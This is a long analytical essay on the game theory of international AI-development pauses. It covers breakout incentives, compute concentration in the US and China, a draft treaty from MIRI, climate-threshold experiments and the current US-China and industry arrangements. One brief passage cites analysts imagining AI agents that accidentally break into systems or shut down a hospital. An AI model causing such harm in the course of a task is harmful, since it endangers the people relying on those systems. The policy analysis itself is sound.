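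Making the violator pause until its rival catches up is also a weak punishment. To gain as much as the punishing country does in the two-country penance, the rival would probably have to pull ahead for a while. The violator would then have to trust the rival to give up that lead when the penance ended, even though the rival would face the same temptation that led the violator to cheat.

Plan A is meant to make progress reversible without relying on trust. Each country would control shut-off switches in the other's new data centres, or both would build their new data centres in third countries, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. If the agreement collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

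This would turn back the agreement clock, which depends on that computing power. But it would not erase discoveries, copies of models or hidden chips. A government might also refuse to let a rival control its data centres, for the same reason that Iraq refused inspections.

### If a breakout decides the contest

Some people think advanced AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define such an advantage as the ability to get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, partly because the country would also have to protect itself from devastating retaliation. But a small lead in AI could grow into a much larger one, and other governments might fear a decisive advantage even if no country could achieve it.

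Patell and Guest also point out that states hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings. After a decisive breakout, the losing country might be unable to impose further consequences.

Even a small chance that a breakout wins permanently makes penance much less effective. Suppose a permanent win gives the violator a payoff of 3.2 in every later period. If the breakout fails, the violator does one period of penance and both countries return to restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, penance deters a breakout only if the chance of a permanent win is at most about 13 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is less than 2 percent.

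Patience makes breaking out more attractive here because the prize lasts forever, although it usually makes an agreement easier to keep. A longer penance would raise both limits, but the punisher would then advance alone for several periods and might itself win permanently.

Gan assumes that the game ends once the rival has responded or the window has closed, which rules out later punishment. The response is credible because a country that discovers a breakout in time gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting.

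But this does not make the agreement renegotiation-proof, since the countries keep racing only because they can't turn back in the model. If they could return to restraint without penance, a violator would get 3.2 if it succeeded and 2.5 if its rival caught it. It would have nothing to lose, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Real governments are probably somewhere in between. They can stop a program, so they may be tempted to forgive a violation. But they can't undo everything the program has achieved, so penance may not fully repair the damage. Gan does not solve a version with renegotiation, but he suggests that regular renewals could make an agreement easier to keep because both countries would have more future cooperation to lose.

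A follower's breakout also might not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that advances throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to gain a lasting advantage before its rival recovers.

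### Whether shallower limits would help

A treaty can reduce these problems by asking for less restraint, so that a country gains less from a breakout. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter much more when the other side has none. Similarly, a country that secretly races at full speed against a rival moving at half speed builds a lead half as fast as it would against one that has stopped.

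In Gan's example, a leader that spends 0.86 percent of its computing power on advancing its AI, instead of the usual 50 percent, can't be overtaken even if the follower races. But its lead may become so small that it would have almost no time to respond.

But shallower limits also reduce the gains that justify monitoring. Suppose a shallower agreement is worth 0.75 more than a race, half the gain from a full pause. If a breakout's advantage over a race also halves, the critical window doubles to 13.8 months, and the two countries never reach an agreement.

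The shallower agreement would last as long as the full pause only if the extra payoff from breaking out instead of complying fell from 0.7 to about 0.16. That could happen if deepening an agreement raises the temptation to cheat much faster than the benefits, as in Downs and colleagues' model of tariffs.

A shallower limit could also be worth having if it were much easier to verify. A cap on the number of chips would slow a secret project, and inspectors could check it without seeing much of a country's research. But it would still allow some progress while the treaty was in force, so even two countries may have to accept a shallower limit to get one they can verify.

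## Whether an agreement between two powers would be enough

The argument that two AI powers could keep a deep agreement assumes that nobody else's restraint matters. If a third country could also reach the frontier of AI development, the two powers would have to bring it into the treaty, stop it some other way, or let it keep developing AI while they paused.

### Why two looks about right

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, with about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and roughly 18 percent everywhere else. American companies also own some of the chips abroad. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power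 at the end of 2025.

The leading models also come from these two countries. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. According to Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute, the best American model was just 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If China can't catch up in chips this decade, a smaller country probably can't either.

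### Who else could reach the frontier

But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and Finke estimates that its models are seven months behind America's. So a country doesn't need a large share of the chips to stay close to the leader. Together, the countries outside the two powers have almost twice as much computing power as China. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with 5 percent of the world's total would progress about 70 percent as fast as one with 10 percent.

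Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have around 5 percent of the world's computing power, China 15 percent, and all other countries except the United States 11 percent. Many governments and companies would share Europe's total and would have to pool it to run a project on China's scale. Some European developers, such as Mistral in France, already train their own models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, so the United States could probably restrain it.

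*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. If that is right, two countries are enough for a two-year pause but not for the five-year pause in Plan A.

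Developers also publish the weights of some models, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

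The lag may grow again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, was significantly worse than the newest frontier models.

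These figures don't mean that a third country is four months behind, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. A treaty that bound China would therefore stop new ones. But nobody can recall the weights already public, so every other country would start the pause with access to a model only months behind the frontier.

To go further, it would need chips, though perhaps not many. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. About 750 H100s running at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic could do this in three months. At 2025 prices they would cost around $23 million, which many governments could afford. But this leaves out the cost of experiments and failed runs. Kimi K2.5 also scored 11 points below the best American model released three months later on Epoch's index,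 where Epoch equates an 8-point gap with a four-month lag.

### Rival companies inside each power

The United States has at least five companies that develop frontier models, and China has at least four. Each government can fine a company, withhold a licence or shut down a data centre, so the companies don't have to keep an agreement by themselves. If they did, there would be far too many of them for it to hold under most payoffs in Barrett's game.

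So rival companies don't add to the number of players as long as their governments control them. That control requires watching more than the famous laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. A government that inspected only those five would probably miss most of the chips.

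Companies can also change what their government wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects firms to lobby against joining a treaty if competitors elsewhere can undercut them. A government that gives in would break or leave the agreement, even if it had the power to enforce it.

### Leakage

Leakage usually cancels part of what the members of a climate agreement achieve. When they burn less oil, for example, its price falls and other countries burn more. Something similar could happen with chips if two powers stopped large training runs, because sellers would look for customers in other countries unless export controls prevented them.

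A pause would also make a frontier project more attractive to a third country. Suppose finishing first in a race is worth 10 to that country and finishing behind is worth 2, as in the RAND example, and a serious attempt costs it 1. If the two leaders are racing, it might have a 5 percent chance of winning. Trying would then gain it only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 before costs, which is less than the attempt costs, so it would stay out. If a long pause by the leaders raised its chance to 50 percent, trying would gain it 4 before costs, and the agreement would have created a third competitor.

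MIRI describes several other forms of leakage. Researchers could move to a country outside the treaty, and even a few might make a big difference there because so few people can advance frontier AI. A member could secretly pay for research abroad. Outsiders could develop better algorithms and chips, and so need fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

### Which outsiders count

In Barrett's repeated game, *N* countries can sustain full cooperation only if *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*. For AI restraint, the letters would mean the following:

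- *c* is what a country gives up by pausing, including useful products, economic growth and military applications.
- *d* is what another country's pause is worth to a country that is also pausing. It includes a lower risk of catastrophe and less danger of falling behind.
- *b* is what another country's pause is worth to a country that keeps advancing. It includes the lower risk and a better chance of winning.

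Nobody has measured these values for AI. But if *b* and *d* are equal, three countries can sustain a full pause only if *c* is at least twice *d*, meaning each country loses at least twice as much by pausing as it gains from another country's pause. People who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous presumably think *d* is large compared with *c*, so by their estimates the condition probably wouldn't hold.

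With *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, it does fail. A punisher gets 3 during the penance whether the treaty has two countries or three. Forgiving gives it 2 in a treaty of two and 5 in a treaty of three, so adding a third country is enough to make the punishers forgive.

Two of the three countries could still keep a treaty between themselves, which would give them 2 each and the outsider 6. This works because each country's restraint in Barrett's game adds a benefit whatever the others do. If the outsider could cause the same catastrophe on its own, the two members might each give up 4 and get almost nothing in return. They would need the outsider's restraint as well, and in Barrett's model a treaty with three members would fail.

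The treaty could instead name one punisher for each violator, as in Froyn and Hovi's model. But the third country would then take no part in the punishment and would have a reason to press for the violator to be forgiven.

*N* includes only countries that could reach the frontier if they chose to. A country that depends on the two powers for chips doesn't count for as long as their refusal to supply it keeps it from advancing. A country that only uses AI systems doesn't count either, because its restraint would not make anyone safer.

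Countries can move from one group to another, though. China has relied heavily on foreign chips, yet it is one of the two leading powers. A country that imports tens of thousands of chips before a treaty begins may be able to continue without further supplies. For an agreement between two powers to be enough, other countries would therefore have to remain dependent for as long as the pause lasts.

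### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would begin with the United States and China, which would then use their combined power to restrain everyone else. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction, so they want a halt that could last for decades.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those of more than 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training new models with as much computation as some that anyone can already download. It also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

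Members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council would act by unanimous consent and could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. Other countries could join the treaty but would not automatically get a seat on the Council.

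Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and eventually seize or destroy its hardware. Members would not have to take part in these measures but could not obstruct them. In return for joining, countries would get supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters, and MIRI wants rich members to help poorer ones with the costs.

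A member could leave after a year's notice, during which it would have to help disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same measures as any other outsider. These rules would make it much harder to leave the treaty and free ride.

These rules would be much harder to apply to the two founders. Because the Council needs unanimity, either could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, and the other would have to respond alone. Between the United States and China, then, the treaty would still depend on whether each could deter the other from violating it.

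### Whether two powers could hold the others back

Chip controls are the easiest way to stop an outsider, but the two powers can't impose them alone because the supply chain also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Those governments would have to give up sales and enforce the rules. MIRI accepts this and expects them to join. If they did, an outsider would find it very hard to make advanced chips, and its existing chips would gradually wear out.

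Smuggling is a bigger worry. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. A treaty would turn China from the smugglers' main customer into an enforcer, which should help a great deal. But a third country would need only a tiny fraction of that many chips to train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5.

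Better algorithms would further reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what about 3,900 do today. Progress would probably slow if the two leading countries stopped their research. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the lack of them, but the treaty would have to hold for decades.

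MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. This precedent is discouraging if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence project anywhere could kill everyone, because a treaty on superintelligence would then have to prevent every such failure, while the nuclear treaty could survive one.

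Using force would be most dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine countries that have them would be outside a treaty between the United States and China. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with huge advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A strike on one data centre is much less than an invasion, but the government under attack might not be sure that the attack would stop there.

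The two powers might also disagree about whom to punish. The United States would be reluctant to attack a data centre in Britain, and China might feel the same about one in Russia. Either could use a friendly country as cover for a breakout, and its rival would have trouble telling whose project it was.

Holding back countries with few chips therefore looks manageable for a few years. Holding them back for decades, or holding back a nuclear-armed country that already has many chips, looks much harder. The two powers would do better to bring such a country into the treaty, but the treaty would then have three members and Barrett's limit would apply again.

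### Objections from the countries left out

Many governments would object to the United States and China deciding what they may build. A cluster of 16 H100s, about the size of a well-funded university's, could exceed the draft's monitoring threshold in about a week. A French or Indian university would then need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, although its own government might have no say in the rules.

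*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) criticises treating AI as a contest between two players. Turbov reports that the African Union has refused to be a rule-taker and in 2024 called for global AI governance to reflect the views of the Global South. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) works with the United States, China and India without adopting any one country's approach. In 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, Turbov and his colleagues found broad agreement on priorities such as accountability, data protection and help for workers.

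These documents mostly concern how people use AI. Agreement on data protection doesn't show that countries would accept a cap on training or that a cap would need their consent. Most of the countries Turbov has in mind could not reach the frontier soon, so they don't add to *N*.

The two powers may still need other countries' help. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia would have little reason to police its ports for a treaty it had no part in writing.

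MIRI's draft is less one-sided than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop training large models too. They would still keep most of the world's chips and the best existing models, so a long halt would preserve their lead. Smaller countries would also find monitoring expensive relative to their economies, which is why MIRI wants the founders to pay for much of it.

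A smaller group could avoid some of these disputes by asking for less. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. But these standards would not limit how capable AI becomes, and countries outside the cartel could complain about the arrangement for the same reasons.

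Giving other countries seats on MIRI's Council would answer their main complaint. But the Council must decide unanimously, so each new member could block an amendment or protect an ally that had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The two powers could offer outsiders money and computing power without a veto, but governments that want a say in the rules may not accept these instead.

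## Whether the danger has a known threshold

Barrett's limit applies to a prisoners' dilemma, but a danger with a sharp threshold may not create one. If crossing the threshold would be disastrous for every country, each has a strong reason to stay below it as long as the others do.

### A line that everyone can see

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) adds a disaster of this kind to a model of emission cuts. With the payoffs from the earlier emissions examples, cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Every country also loses *X* if the world's total cuts fall short of a threshold, *T*.

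In one of Barrett's examples there are 20 countries and the threshold is 600, so each has to cut 30 units. Suppose 19 of them do. If the last country cuts only 1 unit, as it would on its own, it saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in ordinary benefits, for a gain of 420.5. But the world then misses the threshold, and the country loses *X*. It therefore does its share if *X* is at least 420.5. For *N* countries with these payoffs, the condition is

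*X* ≥ (*T*/*N* − 1)²/2.

Whether the treaty holds here depends on how much each country has to do, *T*/*N*, so a treaty among 200 countries with a threshold of 6,000 would hold just as well as this one. Because the disaster itself is the punishment, no country has to carry it out, and the members can't undermine the treaty by renegotiating the punishment to forgive a violator.

The countries could still settle on the worse outcome. If each expects the others to cut only 1 unit, none can reach 600 alone, so none tries. A treaty solves this by giving them all a reason to expect the better one.

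In the model, a country is also worse off if it leaves the treaty. If *X* is 800, the other 19 countries can cut 559 units, knowing that the country that left would rather cut the remaining 41 itself than let the disaster happen. As a member, it would have had to cut only 30. This assumes that the remaining members can commit first. A country that convinced them it would do nothing could get them to make the extra cuts instead.

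Avoiding a smaller disaster is worth the cost to the group once *X* reaches 50, but the countries are still in a prisoners' dilemma when *X* is between 50 and 420.5. Barrett finds that no treaty in this example can avoid a disaster in that range.

### When nobody knows where the line is

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 590 and 610. To be safe, each country has to cut 30.5 units. The last unit costs a country about 30 and brings it 1 in ordinary benefits. Skipping that unit now raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points instead of making disaster certain, so the unit is worth cutting only if a twentieth of *X* is at least about 29.

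| Where the threshold lies | Loss that makes safety worthwhile for the group | Loss that makes each country do its share |
|---|---|---|
| At 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

The lower two figures in the last column follow from Barrett's formula for a country's best choice. His own table gives 8,703 and 9,923, apparently because it wrongly multiplies a condition by the number of countries. The true effect is smaller than his table suggests but still large. A range of 100 units makes safety only slightly more expensive for the group, yet the disaster has to be more than seven times as bad before each country will do its share.

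Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If countries know where the threshold is but not how bad crossing it would be, each can weigh its costs against the expected loss.

### What players did

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

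Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Within that range, an expensive chip lowers each student's chance of losing €15 by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15, and pays each student back another €0.05. A selfish student wouldn't buy a chip for €1 to get €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group of ten.

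Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added groups with narrower ranges. With these payoffs, theory predicts that groups can succeed only if the range is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Each row of the table covers ten groups, and the first and last rows come from the earlier experiment.

| Threshold | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
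|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 |

The other six groups in the second row contributed enough to have some chance of avoiding the loss. In the rows below, only one group had any chance, and it was 7 percent. But when the threshold was 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss.

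Students were also much less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known to be 150, 98 percent of them contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with only 18 percent when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In each of the two groups that missed the known threshold, a single student had contributed far less than promised.

Talking probably helped the others succeed. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six faced a known threshold but couldn't communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached it.

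The experiments support the theory of thresholds much better than Helland and Hovi's experiments support Barrett's repeated game. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but didn't make any group safe, partly because contributions below the bottom of the range couldn't prevent the loss. Where every bit of restraint lowers the risk, a partial effort would be worth more.

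### Treaties that only have to coordinate

Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states struggle to contribute voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but coordinate fairly easily. One of his examples is smallpox. A country that eliminated the disease had to keep vaccinating while others still had it, because it could return from abroad. Once every other country had eliminated it, the last one also gained by doing so, because everyone could then stop vaccinating. Governments also knew the exact threshold, which was zero cases.

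His other example is the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions created an artificial threshold by making it worthwhile to join once enough other countries had. In slides from a talk on the same theme, Barrett (2016) asks why climate negotiators use the international system for enforcement, which it does badly, when it is good at coordination.

These two successes suggest that when there is no clear natural threshold, negotiators can sometimes create one by making countries lose something if they stay out. But two cases are not much evidence, and a treaty that looks like coordination in hindsight may have needed a good deal of enforcement to get there.

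### Whether anyone can name the line for AI

In the climate model, disaster depends on the combined actions of all countries, whereas an AI catastrophe would more likely depend on the most advanced system anywhere. If every government knew which system would cause a disaster that no country could escape, none would want to build it, and they would hardly need a treaty.

If countries don't know where the threshold is, each has an incentive to take risks that leave them worse off overall, even when there are only two of them. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps of AI progress, and crossing it would mean a loss of 50 for each country. The next step then carries an expected loss of 0.5 for each. A country that gains 0.8 from the step will take it, although the expected loss to the two countries together is 1. It ignores half of the harm it does, whereas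 one of 20 countries would ignore 95 percent. An uncertain threshold is therefore less damaging with only two powers, but it is still a problem.

Some people have proposed a threshold. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at a fixed amount of computation. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Developers have since trained far more powerful systems without a catastrophe, so if there is a threshold, it is higher than GPT-4.

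The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, but acknowledge that there is no agreed definition. Two of them work at the institute. A government could accept such a ban and still disagree with its rival about how close a particular system was to superintelligence.

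Finke is more doubtful about both kinds of line. Developers would keep improving their data and algorithms under a cap on training compute, so a cap that was safe when countries signed it might not be safe five years later. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe and advise governments when to relax the limits, but Finke expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter and how cautious to be.

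Even a perfectly clear cap would do only part of what Barrett's threshold does. Every country would know what the others had promised, and violations would be easier to recognise. But going slightly over the cap wouldn't set off a disaster, so the threat of punishment by other countries would have to deter violations, and those countries might prefer to forgive them. This difficulty doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, because both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is.

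Recent experience at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell whether even a single model has crossed a threshold. The company defines a level of cyber capability it calls Critical. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described it as the company's first Critical model.

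OpenAI also could rate the model only after building it. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that early warnings of a climate tipping point tend to come late and can be false alarms. Tests of AI systems have at least the first of these weaknesses.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September even though it had crossed the line, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company takes more precautions at the Critical level, which covers one kind of danger. The level is useful for that purpose, but nobody claims that disaster starts there, so a rival government would have little reason to avoid crossing it out of self-interest.

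### If governments disagree about the danger

A known threshold deters only governments that believe in the disaster. Suppose 19 of the 20 countries in the climate example expect to lose 1,000 if the world misses the threshold, but one expects to lose only 100. The sceptic cuts 1 unit. Each of the others would then rather cut about 31.5 units than let the disaster happen, so the world avoids it and the sceptic free-rides on their cuts.

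With AI, if one government builds a catastrophic system, extra restraint by the others won't make up for it. They would have to persuade or pay that government not to build it, or stop it from doing so.

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two countries, the outcome depends on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it would be bad enough, they pause, and if both think it would be relatively mild, they race. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing. A country that doubts whether anyone can win the race has less reason to run it, so this doubt favours a pause, even though doubt about where the danger starts works against one.

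Roussel and colleagues argue that governments will come to see the danger as greater. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows what researchers and the American public think, but it is much weaker evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe, and a treaty would depend on both governments.

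### If the winner expects to escape

A government might accept that the danger is real and still think its own project would be safe. Like the sceptic in the climate example, it would then count only a small part of the disaster as its own loss.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that countries may race even if the winner can't escape the disaster that racing might cause. Suppose whoever deploys an advanced system first has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. Otherwise the first country gains 10 and the second gets nothing. If a country expects its rival to deploy anyway, its expected payoff is −495 if it goes first and −500 if it waits. The expected loss from the disaster is 500 either way, so only the prize affects the country's choice, even if the disaster were ten times as large.

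This is a serious problem once a race is under way, but it depends on the country's restraint having no effect on the risk. If waiting let the rival take more care and lowered the chance of disaster to 45 percent, waiting would be worth −450 and the country would wait. If waiting led the rival to stop too, there would be no disaster. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues ask what the two countries would choose before the race starts.

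Tan suggests sharing the prize, so that a country loses less by coming second. In the example, if the winner had to give the other country half of its gain, going first would have no advantage over waiting. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when it was far ahead, which is when Stafford and Trager expect such bargains to fail.

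## How deep and how broad AI arrangements are so far

No two governments have agreed to limit how capable their AI systems become. The arrangements so far are talks, pledges and declarations, along with one binding law inside the European Union.

| Arrangement | Parties | What it limits | Checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The two governments | Nothing | None agreed | Nothing specified |
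| US–China understanding on military AI, 2026 | The two governments | Major military action without human involvement | No published method | Nothing specified |
| White House accord, 2026 | US government and six companies | No limit on capability | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Pledges to admit evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing | The evaluators themselves | No legal penalty |
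| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Models too risky by each company's own standard | Companies' own reports | No legal penalty |
| AI summit declarations, from 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, the US, Japan and others, but not China | Uses of AI that violate human rights | Governments' own reports | No set penalty |
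| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 27 countries | Some uses, and serious risks from the most capable models | Regulators | Fines or removal from the market |

### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the talks and create a channel for AI incidents.

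*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which commit the governments only to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up the incident channel. The American text doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

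Analysts told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that do serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

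Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it requires almost no restraint. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, Washington would want to explain before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. Neither side gains by abandoning the channel, so it can last without a threat of punishment. But it would do little to expose a breakout, because a country secretly training a more capable system would not report itself.

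Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

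But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account calls for human control of AI but mentions no specific military limits. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the rule would work.

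The rule probably requires little of either country today, since neither seems likely to launch a major operation with no human involved, but it may become more demanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A country could then technically obey the rule while its officers approved whatever the system suggested.

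The governments had also promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected it to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month, and a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

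### Promises by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits what a company may build. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but this achieves little if those rules are weak.

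The American government could turn this accord's promises into law and fine companies that broke them, so the lack of an outside enforcer doesn't explain why the accord is shallow. The government has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a framework ordered in June under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing.

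The companies have also made promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest outside evaluators, to make pacing easier to sustain. But these evaluators would provide only part of the monitoring that an agreement on pace would need, and the companies have not made such an agreement.

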